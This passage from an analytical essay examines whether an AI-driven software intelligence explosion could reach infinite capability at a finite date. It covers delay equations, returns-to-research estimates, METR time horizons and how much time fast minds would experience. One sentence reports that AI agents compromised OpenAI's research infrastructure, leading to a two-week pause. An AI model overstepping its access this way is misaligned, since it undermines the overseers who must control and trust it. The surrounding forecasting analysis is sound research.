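Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a more explosive result, in which progress still accelerates, but more slowly than it would without retraining. It starts from an estimate that, once AI does all AI research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training each new model from scratch raises this to about six, because developers have to use one doubling to shorten training runs. A method that is twice as efficient can produce an equally capable model in half the time, provided that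 the work can be spread over enough chips.

In the accompanying spreadsheet, capability reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it, if the initial training run takes 100 days. With an initial run of 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it. Capability still reaches infinity at a finite date because the calculation lets training keep getting shorter. The note therefore shows how a software loop could meet the Zeno condition for a while, but it doesn't refute Ord's argument, which covers the same mechanism and expects training time to reach a floor.

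There is little public evidence on how far AI had shortened these loops by late 2026. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by mid-August, its research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, and that staff were delegating more complex tasks to them. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such figures measure activity, and that OpenAI itself mentions growing compute as a confounding factor and human steering as a continuing bottleneck. Agents could write more code without the next model arriving any sooner. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, notes that larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking the results may require more resources. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially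 for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

### Many loops running at once

AI companies run many projects at once, so an improvement may arrive every day even if each project takes months. Progress could then look smooth, which raises the question of whether the continuous equations apply after all.

Li and colleagues, who cite Ord, analyse a model that fits this case. Research never pauses, but each gain adds to the AI workforce only after a fixed deployment delay D:

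dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × [kA(t − D)]^λ

Here c and k are constants, and λ and β are the exponents from Jones's growth model, for research labour and for ideas getting harder to find. The substitution B = A^β simplifies the equation to

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^(λ/β)

where C is another constant. The speed of growth now depends only on the value of B a time D earlier. During any period of length D, those earlier values are already settled and finite, so B can rise only by a finite amount. The same holds for the next period and for every one after it. There is no blow-up date, whatever the values of λ and β.

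With Li and colleagues' illustrative values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, capability reaches infinity after 16.65 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay it never does, and the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Capability then grows as a double exponential, as in Ord's loops of fixed length. Running projects in parallel lets more of them finish each month but does not shorten the chain in which one improvement makes the next possible.

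Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar speed limit by tracking one small extra gain. His model has a reproduction number, R, which compares the research productivity that a gain feeds back with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next. More computing power or more researchers can speed up this growth, but the gain can at most be multiplied by R each cycle. With R = 2 and a one-year cycle, it can at most double each year. Going faster requires a shorter cycle or a larger R.

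These results depend on all the feedback being delayed. Li and colleagues say that their proof does not cover a system with an additional, instantaneous feedback channel. A purely mathematical paper shows how much this matters. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, studies equations in which growth depends on the whole past, with older values counting exponentially less. In one of them,

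du/dt = v^p, with p above 1

where v is this weighted total of past values of u. The average delay can be as long as one likes, and u still reaches infinity at a finite date. Some of the feedback comes from the very recent past, and close to the blow-up date the recent values are so large that they outweigh everything older.

Even the shortest real loop takes seconds, so strictly speaking a collection of overlapping loops has no blow-up date. But if loops lasting seconds or hours gave strong enough returns on their own, capability would follow a continuous curve very closely until it was doubling within seconds or hours. Ord thinks the returns would be too weak, since these loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Forethought is more open to this possibility, noting that large improvements in running efficiency, or in methods applied after training, might permit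 a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. Neither view is based on a measurement of how far the short loops can go alone.

### Where the continuous equations still work

A loop made of separate steps can still blow up at a finite date, as the continuous equations predict, if the waits between steps shrink as capability rises. Li and colleagues show this with a model that has no fixed delay, in which improvements arrive one at a time and at random, but more often as capability grows. As the improvements get smaller, the time needed to reach any given capability approaches the value from the continuous equation. With the same illustrative numbers as before, improvements of 1 per cent each give an average blow-up date of 16.7 months, close to the continuous equation's 16.65. If each improvement doubles capability, the average is 19 months and the date varies far more, with nine in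 ten falling between about 10 and 32 months.

If every round takes the same amount of time, the continuous equation eventually stops describing the loop accurately. The next table shows when this happens for the earlier hyperbolic example, dA/dt = 0.25A², split into rounds. Each round increases A by the growth rate at the start of the round multiplied by the round's length. Times are in years.

| Length of a round | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 1 billion times | Infinity |
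|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (continuous) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1 week | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | never |
| 3 months | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 | never |
| 1 year | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | never |

The continuous equation is a reasonable guide until its predicted doubling time falls to about the length of a round. In this example, doubling from capability A takes 2/A years, so the equation becomes unreliable once capability reaches about 2 times its starting level with yearly rounds, 8 times with three-month rounds, and 100 times with weekly rounds. Ord acknowledges that sorting growth by what happens on the way to infinity may not be most useful in a finite world. In the table, weekly rounds remove the blow-up date but delay a billionfold increase by only about ten weeks.

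The later figures in the table also assume that a single round can increase capability almost without limit. With three-month rounds, the round that passes a billion multiplies capability by about 49,000. Nothing in the history of AI suggests that one training cycle could do this. If a round could at most double capability, a billionfold increase would take at least 30 rounds, or seven and a half years at three months each, and growth could never be faster than exponential.

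## Does the evidence point to growth of this kind?

The evidence is inconclusive. Measured AI ability has so far grown roughly exponentially, and estimates of how strongly AI research feeds back into itself fall on both sides of the threshold above which growth would reach infinity at a finite date. Some of this evidence comes from fitting curves to past trends, and the rest from estimating how much progress a given amount of research produces.

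### The population forecast for November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind was about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Any curve proportional to 1/(t* − t)^q solves the power-law equation with r = 1 + 1/q. An exponent of 0.99 therefore gives r = 2.01, which means the population grew at a rate almost exactly proportional to its square.

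The date has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The table compares the formula's figures with the actual mid-year populations, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

Population stayed ahead of the formula until the early 1990s, so for three decades the head count seemed to support the forecast. The failure was visible much sooner in the growth rate. The formula implied that the rate would rise from 1.6 per cent a year in 1965 to 2.7 per cent in 1990, but the real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8 per cent by 1990.

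The usual explanation for the hyperbola is a feedback loop like the one proposed for AI. More people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. The loop works only if prosperity leads to more surviving children. From the 1960s, the world average fell from about five children per woman to a little over two. Population growth slowed because people's behaviour changed, long before it reached the planet's physical limits.

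The philosopher David Thorstad treats the forecast as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He points out that sharply accelerating growth can end with a fairly modest total, since the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion. One failed forecast does not show that every hyperbolic forecast will fail, but this one rested on two thousand years of estimates, while the usual series for AI covers less than ten years.

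### Hyperbolas fitted to AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with 50 per cent probability. In August 2025, just after METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5, a blogger fitted curves proportional to 1/(t* − t)^q to these horizons and reported that they matched the data much better than an exponential. The value of t*, the date at which the curve reaches infinity, depended heavily on q.

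| q | Returns exponent r | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 |

The fit kept improving until q reached 40. The blogger set such high values aside, partly because comparable exponents in physics are usually close to 1. But q = 40 means r = 1.025, which is almost exponential growth, so the improving fit already suggested that the data did not favour an early date.

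A second blogger found a mistake in the comparison. The first blogger had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves, where errors on the longest horizons matter most, but had fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10 per cent error counts the same at any length. Scoring both by their errors on the horizons themselves therefore favoured the hyperbolas. Treating both kinds of curve the same way made the exponential the better fit, as the total squared errors show (with horizons in hours).

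| Curve | Fitted to the horizons | Fitted to their logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.107 | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola with q = 2 | 0.209 | about 6.9 |

The exponential has the smaller error in both columns, and the first blogger accepted the correction. The best-fitting exponential doubled about every four and a half months. A double exponential fitted about equally well, though it predicts much faster growth later. An S-shaped curve, which has more adjustable constants, fitted slightly better and predicts much slower growth later. The dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 have since passed without AI systems becoming able to do arbitrarily long tasks.

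The half-joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) tried the same with five other measures: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by AI, and the yearly number of AI papers on "emergent" behaviour. It fitted the curve k/(t* − t) + c, with separate constants k and c for each measure.

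For four of the five measures, the curve fitted better the later the date, so the "best" date was the last one that the search allowed. Only the count of papers curved towards a particular date, in 2034. Without the papers, the date jumped to the edge of the search. Correcting three wrong MMLU scores did not change the date.

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them grows at an accelerating one, but the data do not support the claim about machines. MMLU scores cannot go above 100 per cent, so they must flatten whatever happens to ability. The fit used the logarithm of text per dollar, and a straight line on that scale means exponential growth. The share of code had only two data points, and a curve with two free constants always fits two points perfectly. The exercise does show how easily a search for a blow-up date can return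 one that the data do not support.

### Why early data cannot settle the date

A curve proportional to 1/(t* − t)^q has a growth rate of q/(t* − t), which barely rises while the date is far away. With q = 1 and a date 200 years off, the growth rate goes from 0.50 to 0.51 per cent a year over the next five years. If w years of data end T years before the blow-up date, the growth rate rises by a factor of (T + w)/T over the period they cover. Over seven years of data, it would double if the data ended seven years before the date, but rise by only a tenth if they ended 70 years before.

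METR's figures do show some acceleration. In an updated analysis from January 2026, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 162 to 223 days for the whole period and from 107 to 161 days for the later part. If the doubling time is falling linearly, as it does in hyperbolic growth, and each estimate is placed at the middle of its period, the doubling time reaches zero in 2028, which is the blow-up date. The confidence intervals also allow a fall from 223 days to 107, which would reach zero in 2026, or from 162 to 161, which would do so after 2300. The figures also fit a single change of pace around 2023 with no further acceleration.

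More data may not help much, because long tasks are hard to measure. Of the 31 tasks in METR's updated set that should take a person eight hours or more, only five have lengths based on timed attempts by people, and METR relies on estimates for the rest. If time horizons shot upwards, METR would run out of tasks that could show it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update on public models, found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

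A deeper problem with extrapolating these trends is that they come from a period when people did most of the research and AI companies rapidly increased their staff and computing power. We cannot infer from steady exponential growth under those conditions what would happen if AI did the research itself on a fixed number of chips, so we need a model of research to answer that question.

### Measuring the returns to research

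The usual starting point is Jones's growth model:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In studies of AI, A is the level of software and L is the amount of research labour. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or when the researchers improve in quality by an equally valuable amount. With λ = 0.6, for example, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Ideas get harder to find, so with a fixed group of researchers, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

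When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the returns exponent is r = 1 + λ − β, so there is a blow-up date if λ is larger than β.

It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but their ratio can be estimated from history. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, δL^λ/A^β. If that rate was roughly steady over some period, L^λ and A^β must have grown in step, and therefore

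λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

The ratio is the number of times software doubled for each doubling of research effort. If the ratio is above 1, r is also above 1, so either number can be used to tell whether there is a blow-up date. They are easy to confuse because several papers use the letter r for the ratio, but a ratio of 2 does not mean that growth is proportional to A².

The next table shows published estimates of the ratio. Tom Davidson of Forethought worked on two of them, first in Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, and then Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The latest is from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) by Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, a research group on AI governance. The paper also collects the earlier results,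 including those by Erdil and colleagues and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | several fields of AI | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
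| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. The central values also depend heavily on judgement, as the steps behind Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 show.

| Step | Ratio after it |
|---|---|
| Measured efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
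| Add the gain in ability from more efficient training | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for computing power for experiments no longer growing | 3 |
| Allow for researchers no longer getting larger machines to explore | 1.7 |
| Allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward steps multiply the measured value by almost three, and the downward ones divide the result by more than three. A moderate change to any step could move the answer across the threshold. Davidson and Houlden say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers. They estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that progress would keep accelerating after full automation, at least at first.

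A ratio of 1.2 implies only a weak acceleration. Their model treats computing power for experiments as a separate input from labour. If computing power is fixed, doubling the labour raises total research input by only about 41 per cent. This halves the effective λ, from their central value of 0.6 to 0.3. With a ratio of 1.2, β is 0.25 and the returns exponent is 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05. At the two ends of their range for the ratio, the exponent is 0.55 and 1.22.

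With r = 1.05, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. The blow-up could still come soon, because the doublings would be short from the start. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and that full automation would make progress about eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take 11 days, and if r stayed at 1.05 for ever, all the doublings together would take about 11 months.

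They do not expect the ratio to stay there. In their simulations it falls with every doubling and reaches zero when software can improve no further. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that ceiling, and growth slows from then on. The ratio also leaves out any minimum generation time. Such a minimum would remove the blow-up date even if λ were much larger than β.

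### Diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that such models assume far more growth than the evidence supports. The main reason is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of the chip research behind Moore's law fell eighteenfold.

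Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not solve the decline in research productivity, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. Even a modest decline becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of improvement.

But the models already include this decline as the exponent β, and a blow-up requires only that λ be larger than β. Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of an intelligence explosion build diminishing returns into their models. The chip figures favour the defenders, even though chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, doubling every two years gave about 21 doublings of transistor counts. Research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, to offset the fall in productivity. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If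 twice as many transistors did twice as much chip research, λ would be well above β.

Thorstad also argues against that last assumption. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. This objection is stronger than the fishing argument, because if research ability rose only with the logarithm of computing power, L in Jones's equation would be proportional to ln A, and growth would eventually be slower than exponential for any positive β.

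But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. If a rating rises linearly, those odds rise exponentially. Jones's equation also does not require a scale of intelligence, because if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is smarter.

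The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability can have large effects, citing the gap between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment near the beginning of the field, before researchers had used up the easy ideas. The ratios in the table of estimates are limited in a similar way. They describe only the past decade or so of progress, and a blow-up would require the ratio to stay above 1 through many more orders of magnitude.

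### More copies or better ones

The reply about copies works only if more copies can make up for limited ability, which Tadepalli doubts is always possible. In the basic Jones model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If technology rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ per cent. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, there is a blow-up date exactly when

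λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Either condition can fail while the other holds. If AI becomes cheaper but does not learn new tasks, the remaining human tasks limit the speed of the whole process. In Thorstad's example, speeding up nine-tenths of a process without limit makes the whole only ten times faster. The limit in Tadepalli's model is also tenfold when σ = 0, but it is about 370-fold at the central value of σ = 0.61. If AI learns new tasks without becoming cheaper, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and total AI labour stays the same.

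Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives a ratio that must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates both ratios from growth rates in recent data. For efficiency, AI's output per unit of computing power has grown at about 0.92 a year (in natural logarithms) and the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown at 0.86, which gives a ratio of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking. This gave a ratio of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

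Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. One simulation drew each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. In 49 per cent of cases, both ratios were above 1, and in another 37 per cent, only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

The estimates of efficiency vary widely. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates between 0.09 and 1.17. Used alone, the highest would give a ratio of 1.36 and the lowest 0.10. The lowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without later innovations. The researchers accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more as models get larger. If this is right, much of the past gain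 depended on growing computing power, and a loop running on fixed chips might not repeat it.

Tadepalli's model also keeps some tasks for humans at every level of technology, so it does not describe what happens after full automation. In the model, an AI that became much better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task.

### Whether experiments would hold research back

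AI research also needs computing power to test ideas, and a larger workforce of AI researchers would have to share it. If research required labour and experiments in fixed proportions, extra researchers would add nothing once the chips were fully used. The labour term in Jones's equation would then stop growing, leaving an exponent of 1 − β, and there would be no blow-up date however clever the researchers were.

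Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs must be combined in fixed proportions. Between zero and 1, research output approaches a ceiling as labour increases. Above 1, labour can replace computing power so well that a fixed number of chips does not limit research. The best-known estimates, by Whitfill and Wu in 2025, fall on opposite sides of 1 depending on how computing power is counted. They found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research. They found −0.10, which is zero within the margin of error, when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models.

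The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments needing a lot of computing power could slow the loop, but conclude that there are possible workarounds, such as better algorithms that reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Davidson and Houlden add that companies' largest models have grown along with their computing power in recent years, so companies have not been able to run more experiments at full scale, yet software has still improved. They also cite a survey in which AI researchers expected a tenfold cut in computing power to slow their progress by only 40 per cent. This is an opinion about human teams, though, and those teams have never had to share their chips with thousands of AI systems doing research.

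Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity in their model to exactly 1. With any lower value, the acceleration would eventually stop if the supply of chips for experiments stayed fixed. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model but calls them one of the biggest potential obstacles. If research input included the computing power used for experiments as well as staff, its growth would rise from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year. The efficiency ratio would then fall from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold.

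### How much of the research AI does

All these estimates concern a loop in which AI does the research, or a rapidly growing share of it. AI companies are moving in that direction, but people still do essential parts of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete researchers' tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed without human help.

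| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The gains since March are fast, but they cannot show which growth curve AI is on, because there are only two dates and a success rate cannot rise above 100 per cent.

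The amount of AI labour is growing quickly too. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), put the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although the company had much more computing power than the year before. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

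Deciding what to work on seems to be one of those tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. They could also stop the process. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

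Success rates on delegated tasks do not show what share of all AI research is automated, because they leave out the work that researchers never delegate. Anthropic has come closer to measuring that share by dividing its own model research into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it takes, and rating how far AI can do it. But it has published only the overall shares, so Tadepalli could not use the individual ratings and had to estimate the human-only share from time horizons.

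## How far away is the date for a mind that speeds up with the process?

In the doubling series, the blow-up date is four calendar years away for a human but infinitely far away for a mind that speeds up with the process, because each doubling takes that mind two subjective years. Many, but not all, kinds of singular growth have this property, which depends on the gains making individual minds faster.

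### Subjective time as an integral

Write v for a mind's speed, with human speed as 1. In a short calendar period dt, the mind has v dt of subjective time. Its subjective time S since the start is therefore the integral of its speed:

S = ∫ v dt, from 0 to t

In the smooth version of the doubling series, v = 4/(4 − t), with t in years. The integral is

S = 4 ln[4/(4 − t)]

and solving this for speed gives v = e^(S/4). Measured in subjective years, the hyperbola has become an ordinary exponential. Speed grows by about 28 per cent per subjective year and doubles every 2.8 subjective years. (The figure is 2.8 instead of 2 because speed in the smooth version rises during each doubling, while in the original series it jumps at the end.)

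| Calendar time left | Speed | Subjective years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2.8 |
| a day and a half | 1,000 | 27.6 |
| 2 minutes | 1 million | 55.3 |
| 0.13 seconds | 1 billion | 82.9 |

The subjective total has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. An insider aged 25 at the start would turn 65 about an hour and a half before the end of year 4, and 100 just under a second before it. For every further 2.8 subjective years, the insider's speed would have to double again.

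### Which returns exponents put the date infinitely far away

A mind's speed can grow without limit as the date approaches and still leave the mind only a finite amount of subjective time. Let τ be the number of calendar years left before the date, and suppose the mind's speed is τ^(−p) subjective years per calendar year. If p is below 1, the subjective time left is τ^(1−p)/(1 − p), which is finite. With p = 0.5 and one calendar year left, the mind has only two subjective years left. If p is 1 or more, the remaining subjective time is infinite.

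To connect p with the returns exponent r, suppose that speed is proportional to capability A, and that dA/dt = kA^r. Near the blow-up date, A grows as τ^(−1/(r−1)), so p = 1/(r − 1). This is at least 1 when r is above 1 but no higher than 2. A change of clock gives the same answer more directly. If speed equals A, then dS = A dt, and

dA/dS = kA^(r−1)

Switching from calendar time to subjective time thus lowers the exponent from r to r − 1, so an insider reaches the date in finite subjective time only if r is above 2. In the next table, speed starts at human level and initially grows at 25 per cent a year.

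| r | Calendar years to infinity | Subjective years to 1,000 times | Subjective years to 1 billion times | Subjective years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40 | about 2,200 | about 560 million | never |
| 1.5 | 8 | 245 | about 253,000 | never |
| 2 | 4 | 27.6 | 82.9 | never |
| 2.1 | 3.6 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

The insider sees steady exponential progress only when r = 2. When r is between 1 and 2, an outsider sees growth speed up towards infinity, while the insider sees the percentage growth rate fall.

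In the example where each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the blow-up comes after eight calendar years. The tenth doubling takes about eight weeks for a human observer and 77 years for the insider. Robin Hanson objected that smarter beings might take longer over each step. In this example they do by the insider's clock, but the calendar date of the blow-up is still finite.

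Most estimates for AI research rely on Jones's growth model. With a fixed number of chips, the model's returns exponent r is 1 + λ − β, which is always below 2 because λ is at most 1 and β is positive. If the model is right and all the gains go into speed, the insider never reaches the date and sees growth that is slower than exponential.

If A grows at a rate dA/dt = f(A), the date is infinitely far away for an insider when the integral of A/f(A) up to infinity is infinite. The function A² ln A meets this condition, but A²(ln A)² does not.

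### What an exponent above 2 would require

If the exponent were above 2, a finite amount of thought would be enough to reach infinite speed. Moravec's 1999 equations help show why. When computers do all the work, knowledge W grows at a rate equal to their speed V, so W also measures the total thought so far, which is subjective time up to a constant. Since V = exp(W), speed grows exponentially with the amount of thinking done.

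The solution is W = log(−1/t), where the blow-up date is t = 0. Between t = −1 and t = −0.000001, speed rises a millionfold, but W rises only from 0 to 13.8. Like the original, Moravec's weaker links, such as V = exp(√W) and V = W², give a finite speed for any finite W, so speed can become infinite only after an infinite amount of thought.

With r = 3, by contrast, ideas get easier to find, and each doubling takes half as much research as the one before. In the last row of the table, the insider needs two subjective years for the first doubling, one for the second and six months for the third, and completes infinitely many doublings in four subjective years.

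Even then, the insider's wait is finite only if improvement is perfectly smooth. A real loop improves in rounds, and by Ord's theorem it must complete infinitely many of them to reach infinity. If every round takes at least some fixed amount of thought, even a single computing step, infinitely many rounds take an infinite amount, whatever the value of r.

Suppose that r = 3 and every round takes one subjective week. The rounds get shorter in calendar time as the insider speeds up, so an outsider still counts only about two years to the blow-up date. The insider passes a thousand times human speed after 4.1 subjective years and a billion times after 4.2. From then on, each subjective week roughly squares the speed, and ten weeks later the speed would be a number with thousands of digits. The insider never reaches infinity, so the blow-up date is again infinitely far away in subjective time,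 but this doesn't give the insider much more time to do anything about the growth.

### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. He argued that to minds running on ever-faster computers, life inside would seem normal, while the outside world would appear to slow down and finally stop.

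The slowdown would soon matter. At a million times human speed, a mind has a subjective year every 32 seconds, and a three-second spoken sentence takes 35 subjective days. Light covers only 300 metres per subjective second, and a message sent through optical fibre to the far side of the Earth takes more than a subjective day to arrive. At a billion times human speed, the same message takes about three subjective years, and light covers 30 centimetres per subjective second. Even a single mind would then have to fit into a small space for its parts to exchange signals quickly.

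Hutter compares this to a fall into a black hole with the roles reversed. An astronaut who falls in crosses the black hole's edge, the event horizon, after a finite time on the astronaut's own clock. A distant observer sees that clock slow down and never sees the crossing. In a speed explosion, the insider has endless time and sees the people outside slow down as the date gets closer without ever arriving.

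The comparison describes what each party would see, but the cause is different. Gravity makes clocks near a black hole run at a different rate from distant ones. A fast mind and a human in the same room would always agree on the time shown by the wall clock. The only difference is that the fast mind would do more thinking between ticks.

Hutter also suggests that perhaps neither insiders nor outsiders would notice an explosion. This is convincing for insiders, at least if only speed changes. Their ordinary computers run on the same improving hardware as their minds, so a calculation that used to take a subjective hour still takes one. Insiders could therefore detect the exponential growth in the first table only by looking at something that had not sped up, such as a human or the Sun. If the minds were also becoming more intelligent, they could notice that they were solving problems they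 previously could not solve.

The suggestion is weaker for outsiders. Humans could follow only a shrinking share of what the fast minds did, but they could time the same calculation every few months and see it finish sooner. They could also see anything the fast minds built in the outside world.

### Faster minds or more of them

The argument assumes that gains make each mind faster, but they could instead increase the number of minds. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run each AI researcher at twice the speed, or run twice as many at the old speed. With more researchers at the old speed, no individual gains subjective time. Solomonoff's model works this way, because the money buys additional researchers. In the case where the blow-up comes after 11 years, a researcher present from the start would experience 11 years, while the community as a whole would do an infinite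 amount of thinking, divided among ever more minds.

The subjective time that passes depends heavily on whether the gains go into speed or copies. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate implies r = 1.05, with a first doubling of 11 days. Suppose r stayed at 1.05, which they do not expect, and the AI researchers started at human speed. If all the gains went into speed, the researchers would be a thousand times faster after about three months and would have lived 33 subjective years. After seven months they would be a billion times faster and would have lived about 16.5 million subjective years. If all the gains went into copies, each original researcher would have lived seven months by then.

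The gains could also be split between faster minds and more minds. Suppose the speed of each mind grows as A^a, with a between 0 and 1, while the number of minds grows as A^(1−a). If the split does not change r, an individual's subjective time is the integral of A^a/(kA^r) over A, which is infinite when a is at least r − 1. This requires putting all the gains into speed if r = 2, but an a of 0.05 is enough if r = 1.05.

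In that second case, the infinite subjective distance may amount to little. With a = 0.05, a billionfold increase in capability makes each mind only 2.8 times faster. At Davidson and Houlden's pace, an insider would have lived about 11 subjective months by then, while everyone else would have lived seven calendar months. The wait is infinite because the insider's time keeps growing with the logarithm of capability, but nearly all of that time would come after capability had passed any level a real system could reach.

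The insider also has to last through the whole process. If developers train a new model in every round, that model carries out the next round, and the old one may no longer be running. The endless subjective years are then split among a succession of minds, each of which lives through only a small part. A single mind would experience the whole wait only if it kept its identity while its hardware and software improved, as an uploaded human might.

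### Work that keeps to outside clocks

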